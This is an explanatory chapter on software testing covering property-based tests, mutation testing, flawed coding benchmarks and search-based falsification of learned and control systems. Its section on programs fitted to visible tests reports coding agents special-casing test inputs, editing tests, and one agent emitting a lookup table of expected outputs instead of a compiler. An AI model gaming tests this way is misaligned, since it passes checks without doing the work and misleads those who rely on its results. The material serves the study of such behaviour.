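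Comparing property tests with unit tests one for one favours the property tests. A property test normally runs the code about 100 times, while a unit test may run it once. Property tests may also cover more code. The developers of Hypothesis examined 28,928 tests and found that they ran about 30 lines of the user's code on average, but some covered all or much of a program. Programmers also choose which functions get property tests, and they may choose those with the clearest rules.

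An average per test also doesn't measure how many mutants each suite detects in total. Suppose a project has one property test that detects 50 mutants and 200 unit tests that each detect a different mutant. The ratio per test is 50 to 1, but the unit tests together detect four times as many mutants. The study therefore supports adding property tests to a suite that has none, but not the claim that replacing unit tests with property tests would find 50 times as many faults. A fairer experiment would give programmers the same functions and the same amount of time to write either kind of test.

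Ravi and Coblenz also found that, of the mutants that the property tests detected, 76 per cent were caught within the first 20 inputs. This percentage leaves out mutants that the tests never detected, so it doesn't show that 20 inputs are nearly enough. It does suggest that most of the detected mutants were easy to trigger. For 20 inputs to have an even chance of exposing a fault, about 3.4 per cent of inputs must trigger it. Far fewer inputs trigger a fault like the one in dateutil, which occurs only when the year equals the seconds.

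They found that tests that checked for exceptions, value types or an item's presence in a collection were over 19 times more effective than other kinds of property test, which seems to contradict the advice to prefer strong properties. This may be because many small random changes to code make it crash or return the wrong type of value, which even a weak check detects. The quicksort fault does neither, so this result is a poor reason to use only such checks.

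### Agents that write property tests

Thinking of properties takes time, and language models can now do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes a Claude Opus 4.1 agent instructed to read a Python module, propose properties that its documentation or code supported, test them with Hypothesis and report any failure it judged to be a real bug. The agent produced 984 reports across 100 packages.

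Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn at random from the 80 per cent that the model ranked highest. They judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs (95 per cent confidence interval, 42 to 70 per cent) and 32 per cent to be both valid and worth reporting. Their initial judgements agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so they settled their differences by discussion. Of the 21 reports that scored full marks on a later ranking, 18 were valid.

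Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by assuming that 56 per cent of all 984 reports are valid. This cost is probably too low, since the sample excluded the lowest-ranked fifth of reports. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking the reports.

The best-known bug the agent found was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. NumPy can draw random numbers from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive values. The agent tested whether every number drawn was at least zero and found that some were negative. The researchers traced this to subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses most of the accurate digits. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but the NumPy maintainers accepted one that the researchers wrote.

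In a report about dateutil, the agent wrongly assumed that the library's Easter function should always return a Sunday, and found years in which the function's Julian calendar option returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, but accepted that it was confusing. The option returns a Julian date, which Python treats as Gregorian. In 2024, for example, Orthodox Easter fell on 22 April in the Julian calendar, which was Sunday 5 May in the Gregorian calendar. Python reads 22 April 2024 as a Gregorian date, which was a Monday.

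### How many known bugs the agents find

Reviewing an agent's bug reports shows how many are valid, but not how many bugs the agent missed. To measure missed bugs, Jing and colleagues put 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and divided them among 100 problems. Each agent received a library containing the bugs, its documentation and existing tests that all passed. A bug counted as found if one of the agent's tests failed on the faulty library and passed once the researchers removed only that bug.

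The study compared two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails because of a bug. The property-testing prompt told the agent to use Hypothesis, cover everything in the documentation and look for particular kinds of property. The table gives the average share of bugs found for five of the nine models.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt | Difference in percentage points |
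|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

With the property-testing prompt, the shares across all nine models ranged from 42.1 to 83.4 per cent. The large gain for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of its skill with properties. Under the open-ended prompt, it found at least one bug in 97 per cent of the problems but tended to stop there, after a median of two tests. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and full coverage of the documentation, without listing kinds of property, produced almost all of the gain. The list did raise Qwen 3.6 Plus's share by about 7 points.

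No agent used Hypothesis under the open-ended prompt, so Sonnet 4.6 found more than three quarters of the bugs with inputs it chose itself. This is a strong result for chosen examples, particularly since Jing and colleagues had selected bugs that property tests could find. They had also removed problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 solved completely in a trial run, which may have lowered those two models' scores.

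In a sample of failures under the property-testing prompt, 62 per cent came from the input generator. In half of these, the agent had discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In one case, the bug affected searches for an item already in a list, and Sonnet 4.6 had told Hypothesis to skip every such search. In the other half, the agent had chosen a range of values that excluded the trigger. Under the open-ended prompt, the most common mistake was a wrong expected result, at 59 per cent.

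The two approaches fail in different ways, so using both can help. With the property-testing prompt, Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 87 per cent of the bugs, meaning it found each of them in at least two of three runs. Adding the bugs it reliably found with the open-ended prompt raised this to 95 per cent. Some of the increase may come from having six runs instead of three, but a tester who already has good hand-chosen examples should keep them when adding property tests.

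## Checking that the tests can detect a wrong program

A passing test is evidence that a program is right only if the test would have failed on a wrong one. Mutation testing checks this by running the tests on many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change each. If all the tests pass on a mutant that behaves differently from the original, they would also miss that mistake in the real program.

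### Mutating the parcel-price program

Suppose the parcel shop's program goes through four lines in order:

1. If the weight is below 0 kg or above 30 kg, reject it.
2. If it is at most 2 kg, charge 5.
3. If it is above 2 kg and below 10 kg, charge 9.
4. Otherwise, charge 15.

The shop's five tests check that the program rejects −3 and 45 kg, and charges 5, 9 and 15 for 1, 5 and 20 kg. All five pass, and together they run every line. A mutation tool then changes the program by fixed rules, such as replacing "below" with "at most" or deleting a condition. These are seven of the mutants it could make.

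| Mutant | Change | Effect | Do the five tests detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Line 1: delete "or above 30 kg" | 45 kg costs 15 | Yes |
| B | Line 3: charge 8 instead of 9 | 5 kg costs 8 | Yes |
| C | Line 2: "below 2 kg" instead of "at most 2 kg" | 2.00 kg costs 15 instead of 5 | No |
| D | Line 1: "at least 30 kg" instead of "above 30 kg" | The program rejects 30.00 kg | No |
| E | Line 3: "at least 2 kg" instead of "above 2 kg" | None | No |
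| F | Line 1: "at most 0 kg" instead of "below 0 kg" | The program rejects 0.00 kg instead of charging 5 | No |
| G | Line 3: "at most 10 kg" instead of "below 10 kg" | 10.00 kg costs 9 instead of 15 | No |

Mutant E always gives the same result as the original, because line 2 has already dealt with 2.00 kg. No test can detect such an equivalent mutant, so the tester leaves it out of the count. The mutation score is

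detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 / (7 − 1) ≈ 33%.

The undetected mutants are more useful than the score. Groce, who connects mutation testing with Popper's ideas, argues that a tester who finds a meaningful change that no test detects must accept at least one of three conclusions:

- The tests are too weak. Mutants C and D charge the wrong price for 2.00 kg and reject a valid parcel of 30.00 kg, and the shop has no test at either weight.
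- The specification is incomplete. Mutant F differs from the original only at 0.00 kg, where the shop's rule is unclear. The shop has to decide what it wants before anyone can write the test.
- The program is wrong. Mutant G charges 9 for 10.00 kg, which is the correct price, so the mutant is right and the original is not. Groce describes this case as one where the specification is wrong too, but here the rule was right and the tests simply missed the fault.

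Suppose the shop decides that 0.00 kg should cost 5. The tester adds tests at 0.00, 2.00, 10.00 and 30.00 kg. The test at 10.00 kg fails on the original program, so the programmer corrects line 3. The tests now detect all six mutants that are not equivalent, including the one that changes "at most 10 kg" back to "below 10 kg".

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports similar cases among undetected mutants of short programming exercises. One exercise was to count how often a string occurs in a longer one, but no test covered an empty search string. Another was to merge three dictionaries, but the task did not specify which value to keep when two dictionaries had the same key.

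### Finding a property that is too weak

Mutants can also expose a weak property, even when a tool has checked it on every possible input up to a certain size. In *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues checked a quicksort program with a model checker, which explores all possible values instead of sampling them. Their property required the output to be in order, and the program satisfied it for every array of one or two numbers.

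Groce and colleagues then made 81 mutants, six of which did not compile. With arrays of one number, the check missed 71 of the other 75, since an array of one number is always in order. It missed 26 with arrays of up to two numbers and eight with arrays of up to three. Two of those eight were equivalent to the original program, because they only replaced one way of writing an endless loop with another. Groce and colleagues recommend removing such mutants automatically by compiling each one and comparing the result with the compiled original.

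One of the eight mutants was plainly wrong because it lacked part of the step that swaps two numbers, so it copied one number over the other. The researchers used the tool to find a run that executed the changed code and still passed. In that run, the input was an array of three different numbers, and the output was in order but repeated one number and omitted another. When the researchers also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, the check detected the mutant.

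They also mutated the checking code. Of the 59 mutants that compiled, 40 rejected the correct quicksort, 10 detected fewer faulty programs than the original check, and 9 detected the same number. One of the 10 compared every number with the first instead of with the one before it. It detected four fewer faulty programs than the original, so a tester who looked only at the total could easily have missed the mistake.

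### Line coverage, mutants and real faults

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The shop's first five tests had full line coverage but detected only two of the six non-equivalent mutants, because running a line on one value does not check it on another. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that about half of the generated tests that found faults missed by all existing tests added no line coverage. A team that kept only the tests that raise coverage would have discarded that half.

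*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and mutation score. But nearly all the test suites had coverage close to 100 per cent, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Low coverage is still a warning sign, because a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs.

A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes an earlier study that controlled for coverage and found that mutant detection was related to real fault detection. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past fixes for serious faults. It concludes that when developers introduced these faults, mutation testing would have shown them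 undetected mutants connected with the faults. Developers would still have had to pick out those mutants and write tests for them.

Other researchers doubted that the mutation score itself predicts much, because larger test suites tend to detect both more mutants and more real faults. Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection largely disappeared when they compared suites of the same size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for Java methods with known bugs. They found little sign that suite size explained the relationship. When the models saw the corrected code, mutation scores and some coverage measures helped identify which models' tests would catch real bugs.

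When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was no longer a reliable guide, and the researchers could not use mutation scores at all. Mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program, so a tester would have to discard any test that exposes an existing fault. The method is therefore best suited to judging whether tests will catch future mistakes in code that works now.

Two scores may also differ because the testers counted mutants differently. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one result is 26 per cent with mutants in code that the tests never ran, and 41 per cent without them.

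### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises, was for years a standard measure of how well language models write code. Liu, Xia and colleagues suspected that its tests were too easy to pass (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). They had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, varied these automatically and compared the output of each model's code with that of a reference solution. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764.

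Under the new tests, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about 20 of its 145 accepted solutions were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2 to 63.4 per cent, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher. In one exercise, the program had to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the items and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because the items happened to come out in the right order.

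Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests included a date on the 31st, although the last day of a month is an obvious boundary value.

The researchers then looked for smaller sets of tests that would work almost as well. They kept the original tests and added only the new ones needed to meet a particular goal. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 20 wrongly accepted solutions each set caught, calculated from the published success rates.

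| Goal for the added tests | Average tests per exercise | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run every branch that the full set runs | 11.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Detect every mutant that the full set detects | 11.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Reject every wrong solution by other models that the full set rejects | 13.8 | 16 of 20 |

For GPT-4, choosing tests by mutants worked better than choosing them by coverage, but the selected tests still missed more than half of the wrong solutions. For several weaker models, the two methods performed similarly. Using real wrong programs to choose tests worked best, so testers should keep any they have and run new tests on them.

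### Tests that reject correct programs

Mutation testing cannot show whether tests are too strict. A test that fails on every program would detect every mutant, so testers must first check that the original program passes. That check shows only that the tests accept one correct program, and they may still reject another correct program that works differently.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source projects, had this problem. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the project's code to fix it. Hidden tests, mostly written for the developers' own fix, then check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

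The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For one task they imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests checked all three problems that the developers' fix had solved. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

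These percentages do not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. The 59.4 per cent amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. This makes overly strict tests a bigger problem, since a model that remembers the developers' fix may know a name that nobody could work out from the description.

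OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit could have missed other broken tasks.

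Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak instead of too strict, so incomplete solutions could pass. The agent review flagged 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks for this, and the engineers flagged 9.4 per cent. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required, remembering the developers' solution or submitting an incomplete fix that still passed.

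OpenAI carried out both audits itself and has an interest in the results because its own models are scored on these benchmarks. However, the findings also reflect badly on its earlier judgement, since it had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

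A tester can check whether the tests are too strict by asking someone who has not seen them to write a second program from the specification. If that program fails a test, either the program is wrong or the test requires something the specification does not. For the parcel rule, a test that requires the exact words "Weight too high" would fail a program that correctly rejects a 45 kg parcel with a different message.

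### Programs fitted to visible tests

A programmer who can see the tests can write a program that passes them without doing the job. Suppose the tests for a leap-year program expect yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for 1900 and 2023. A program that answers yes only for 2000 and 2024 passes all four. This is called special-casing, and coding models sometimes do it when they receive the tests with the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists examples in which an agent's code checks for a test's sample inputs or file names.

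*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of a program. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which checked features separately. *SpecBench* then ran an average of 93 hidden tests per task, which combined the same features and added no new requirements. It calculated the overstatement as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

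In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. In one extreme case, the agent Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and instead stored the right output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search software selected programs by their visible score, so it chose the table.

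The researchers call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which is misleading because, by their own count, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. An honest programmer who found it hard to combine the features would also produce a gap, so the size of the gap is not a measure of how often agents special-case the visible tests.

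*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated deliberate violations better. It altered tests to contradict the specification, and told models to follow the specification and report faulty tests. Any program that passed had therefore broken the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, passed the altered tests in 76 per cent of tasks adapted from SWE-bench in which one test's expected result had been changed, but in only 2.9 per cent of a set of smaller exercises. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that treated the tests as special cases, while Anthropic's mostly edited the tests.

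### Hidden tests, fresh inputs and properties

Hiding the tests reduced these violations to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. Visible tests can legitimately help a programmer by clarifying a vague specification. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks, but did not stop special-casing. Clear instructions also helped. On the smaller exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report a faulty test, instead of only forbidding it to change the tests.

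Telling a model to ignore tests that it can see is less effective. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models gained almost as much from visible tests when told not to use them. Showing a model only whether its program passed may not be enough either. In an experiment in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), models revised failing code to pass a set of generated tests. Of 22 revisions that passed, 14 failed a separate set of hidden tests. The rate of such failures was still high when the models saw only a pass or fail result instead of the generated tests.

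Fresh random inputs can expose a program that relies on a stored table of answers. The leap-year program that answers yes only for 2000 and 2024 is wrong on 96 of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000. If the tester can look up the right answers, ten random years from that range would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94 per cent.

A property can expose the fault without those answers. For example, there are 97 leap years from 1601 to 2000, but the program finds only one. Requiring the same answer for years 400 years apart is a poor choice here, because the program answers no for almost every year. That check fails only when the earlier year is 1600, 1624, 2000 or 2024.

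Hidden tests lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between versions of a program or add the failures to a model's training data. A tester can keep one set for regular use and save another for the final decision. If the program fails the final set and the programmer revises the program in response, the tester needs new tests for the next decision.

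## Searching for failures of learned models and control systems

The tester of the parcel program knew to try 2, 10 and 30 kg because those weights appear in the price rule, and boundary-value analysis depends on having such numbers. Nobody has written down how far the lower curve of a 5 can close before it becomes a 6, and a model that reads handwriting changes its answer at points that no programmer chose. The tester therefore has to search for inputs on which the model fails.

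### Three different edges

With a learned model, a tester has to keep three edges apart:

- The edge of a class in the specification is where the right answer changes. For handwriting, this is where people stop reading a 5 and start reading a 6, and they may disagree about the cases in between.
- The model's decision boundary is where its own answer changes.
- The edge of the training data is where the examples run out.

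An ordinary program has only the first two boundaries, which Dobslaw and colleagues call expected and actual. A learned model also has the third. An input can lie near one boundary and far from the others, as these imaginary images show for a model trained on white digits on a black background.

| Image | Edge of the class | Decision boundary | Edge of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 that some people read as a 6, and that the model firmly calls a 5 | Near | Far | Far |
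| A neat 5 that the model almost calls a 3 | Far | Near | Far |
| A neat 5 in red on blue, which the model firmly calls a 5 | Far | Far | Near or beyond |

The clearest failures are inputs that people agree belong to one class but the model assigns to another. If people disagree about an image, the model's answer is weak evidence of a fault. The model's confidence score is only a rough guide to how far an image is from the decision boundary, since a small change to the pixels can sometimes reverse a confident answer.

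### The search loop and the margin

Search-based testing is a loop with four parts. A generator turns a list of numbers into an input, such as the speed of the car ahead at ten moments. A simulator runs the system on that input, or the model processes it directly. A score measures how close the result came to a failure. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next list of numbers, and the loop repeats until it finds a failure or reaches a set limit.

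Suppose a car's cruise control must keep it more than 5 m from the car ahead. The margin of a run is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run, minus 5 m.

| Run | Smallest distance | Margin | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 m | 7 m | Met |
| B | 6.5 m | 1.5 m | Met |
| C | 4.2 m | −0.8 m | Broken |

The margin shows that B came much closer to a failure than A, although both would get the same pass-or-fail score. The optimiser can then try inputs similar to B's, perhaps with the car ahead braking a little harder. A smallest distance of exactly 5 m breaks a requirement of "more than 5 m" but gives a margin of zero, so the tester should decide in advance how to treat zero.

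Following the margin downhill can also leave an optimiser stuck in a local minimum. Harder braking by the car ahead may reduce the distance between the cars until the emergency brake triggers, after which the distance grows again. The actual failure may involve gentle braking on a bend, where the radar stops detecting the car ahead. An optimiser that makes only small changes to B might never find that failure.

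### Requirements about time

Many requirements for control systems specify when something must happen. Engineers write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The logic also gives every run a margin, which measures how far the run is from the boundary between meeting and violating the requirement.

| Statement | Its margin |
|---|---|
| The gap is more than 5 m now | The gap minus 5 |
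| Not A | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A, during a stated period | The smallest margin of A in that period |
| Eventually A, during a stated period | The largest margin of A in that period |

The cruise-control requirement is an "always" statement, but the rules can also be combined. Suppose a driver may briefly come closer than 10 m, but at every moment in the first 3 seconds, the gap must exceed 10 m at some point within the next 2 seconds. The gap, measured once a second, is 12, 9, 7, 8, 11 and 13 m. The largest gap in the 2 seconds starting at 0 is 12 m, which gives a margin of 2. The margins for the windows starting at 1, 2 and 3 seconds are −1, 1 and 3. The smallest margin is −1, so the run breaks the requirement, and the tester can see that the problem begins 1 second into the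 run.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings, none afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at about 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of −0.21. The car in the first run also exceeds 120, but only after the 20 seconds, when the requirement no longer applies.

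Taking the smaller of two margins causes trouble when the quantities have different scales. Suppose the speed must stay below 120 and the engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 100 and 4,650 revolutions, the margins are 20 and 100, so the overall margin is 20. The optimiser then tries to raise the speed, which is 17 per cent below its limit, rather than the engine revolutions, which are only 2 per cent below theirs.

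### Optimisers and the ARCH-COMP competition

The margin can jump or change direction suddenly because the rules switch between smallest and largest values. Most tools therefore use methods that need only the margin's value, not its slope. Researchers compare these tools every year in ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that analyse cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software). *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight entrants in the falsification category. The table shows how the main methods choose the next input.

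| Method | How it chooses the next input | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | It ignores the margins | Baseline for comparison |
| Simulated annealing | It makes random changes, keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a dead end | ATheNA |
| Evolution strategy | It draws a group of inputs around a centre and moves the centre towards the best ones | ForeSee |
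| Bayesian optimisation | It estimates the margin of untried inputs and tries those with a low or very uncertain estimate | Ψ-TaLiRo |
| Surrogate model | It searches a fast approximation of the system, then checks the result on the original | ARIsTEO |
| Reinforcement learning | It learns from rewards which input to apply at each step of a run | CRLFal |
| Language model | It reads the requirement and earlier results, then proposes inputs | GLLMPro |

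ForeSee also addresses the scale problem by choosing which part of a requirement to pursue, so it does not have to compare speeds with engine revolutions.

The rules called for ten trials on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The next table gives results for three requirements for the simulated car, with inputs in a fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials.

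| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |

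A guided search can do much better than chance on the speed limit requirement, which random search failed to break in about 15,000 simulations. But random search succeeded more often than ARIsTEO on the engine requirement. It also broke a requirement about third gear after 1.5 simulations on average, so that requirement is of little use for evaluating optimisers. Testers should always run a random search first, because it is easy to set up and shows whether a more sophisticated method is worth the effort.

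GLLMPro, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, found an input that broke the speed limit on its first simulation in every trial. Anyone who knows what a throttle does would start with full throttle, but a numerical optimiser receives only a list of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool that also gives the language model information on how the outputs changed during each run. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements. These results may overstate how well language models perform, because the benchmarks have been public for years and have informative signal names. On the fourth-gear requirement, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random search.

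In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced five artificial models because the field had too few benchmarks. The models' outputs have names such as "b", so the models could also be used to test how much language models depend on familiar words.

Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2026. Teams ran their own experiments, some skipped requirements, and some tuned their tools for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo's team had submitted no new results and had shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system. Simulation counts can also understate the work involved. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the most successful tool of 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but only after training.

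The organisers replay the submitted inputs to check that they break the requirements. This is good practice for any tester, since mistakes in a search's scoring can make it report failures that aren't real. FalCAuN checks signals only at separate moments, and replays did not confirm some of the failures it reported. In another case, the validator rejected inputs with a throttle angle of exactly 61.2 degrees because the rules required less than 61.2. The original values were just below the limit, but the file format had rounded them up.

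A search that finds no failures may have used the wrong method. On a requirement about the distance between two cars, random search found no violations in ten trials, while CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten. Estimates of the size of the failure region can also be misleading. Ψ-TaLiRo's Part-X method found violations of a requirement about second gear in all ten trials, yet its estimated upper bound on the size of the failure region was zero to the printed precision. The region cannot be that small, because random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement.

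### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search for the lowest margin tends to find extreme situations, such as a radar failure during an emergency stop in fog. An engineer may care more about a slightly less serious failure that happens every week. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore separates three tasks, which are finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails.

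Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It usually chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, one step at a time, and gives a higher reward for failures caused by more probable disturbances. The tester must supply a model of how probable each disturbance is.

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* gives two ways to combine a run's margin with its probability. Let c be the run's ordinary cost, which here is its margin, and p its probability. The search looks for the run with the lowest new cost. Ideally, the new cost is c for a run that passes and −p for a run that fails, so that every failure ranks ahead of every pass and the most likely failures rank first. A simpler cost, c − λp, where λ sets how much probability matters, uses one formula for every run and may be easier to optimise. The next table compares the two costs using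 invented figures.

| Run | Margin | Probability | Ideal cost | Simpler cost, λ = 10 | Simpler cost, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes gently | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −298.5 |
| It brakes hard on a wet road | −0.8 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.9 | −10.8 |
| It brakes hard and the radar fails | −4.0 | 0.00001 | −0.00001 | −4.0001 | −4.01 |

The ideal cost selects hard braking on a wet road, the more likely of the two failures. With λ = 10, the simpler cost selects the rare radar failure, and with λ = 1,000 it selects gentle braking, which isn't a failure. No value of λ makes the simpler cost select hard braking, because hard braking beats the radar failure only if λ is above about 320 and beats gentle braking only if λ is below about 8. A tester who uses the simpler cost should therefore keep a separate list of every failure the search finds and rank the list by probability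 afterwards.

The search result also depends on the probabilities in the traffic model. If the model makes hard braking ten times rarer than it really is, the search may miss the failure that drivers will encounter first.

### DeepJanus and the frontier of failures

A search for failures can produce inputs that no reasonable person would expect a model to handle. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, try to avoid this with DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other wrongly. They call the boundary between the two the frontier of behaviours. The system has done well if nearly all the failures on this frontier are unreadable digits or impossible roads, but it has a serious weakness if many are ordinary inputs.

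DeepJanus does not change pixels directly. It converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves and moves the points that control them, so the result still looks like pen strokes. It treats a road in the same way, as a curve through a series of points. The search then works as follows:

1. Start from an input that the system handles correctly, make two copies and change one slightly.
2. Run the system on both and give each a score that is positive for correct behaviour and negative for a failure.
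3. Multiply the two scores. A negative product means that the pair straddles the frontier.
4. Save the pair if it differs enough from those already saved. If it resembles a saved pair, keep whichever has the more similar members.
5. Change one member of each promising pair and repeat.

For an image of a digit, the score is the model's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. If the model's confidence for one image of a 5 is 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6", the score is 0.15. If the confidences for the other image in the pair are 0.45 and 0.50, its score is −0.05, and the product of the two scores is negative. When both images are on the same side of the frontier, the product is positive, and reducing it moves at least one of them towards the frontier.

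The score for a driving model is a margin like the one for cruise control. It is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. In a lane 4 m wide, a car that strays 1.4 m from the centre scores 0.6, and one that strays 2.3 m scores −0.3.

To avoid saving the same failure repeatedly, DeepJanus uses a second score, which rewards a pair for being far from the pairs already saved and for having members close to each other. In preliminary runs without the reward for distance, the search covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

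Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each of two systems, a digit classifier and a driving model. The good classifier got 99.11 per cent of ordinary test images right and the poor one 84.34 per cent. The good driving model was trained on 30 varied roads and the poor one on a single wavy road. The researchers counted a digit as valid if a person recognised it as the original digit, and a road as valid if its bends met American design guidelines for the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

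| System | Frontier failures checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Good driving model | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Poor driving model | 229 | 56 (24%) |

In the driving tests, the poor model left the lane on 56 roads that engineers could legitimately build. The good model had only one valid failure, on a road whose tightest bend had a radius of 47.4 feet, barely above the 47-foot minimum.

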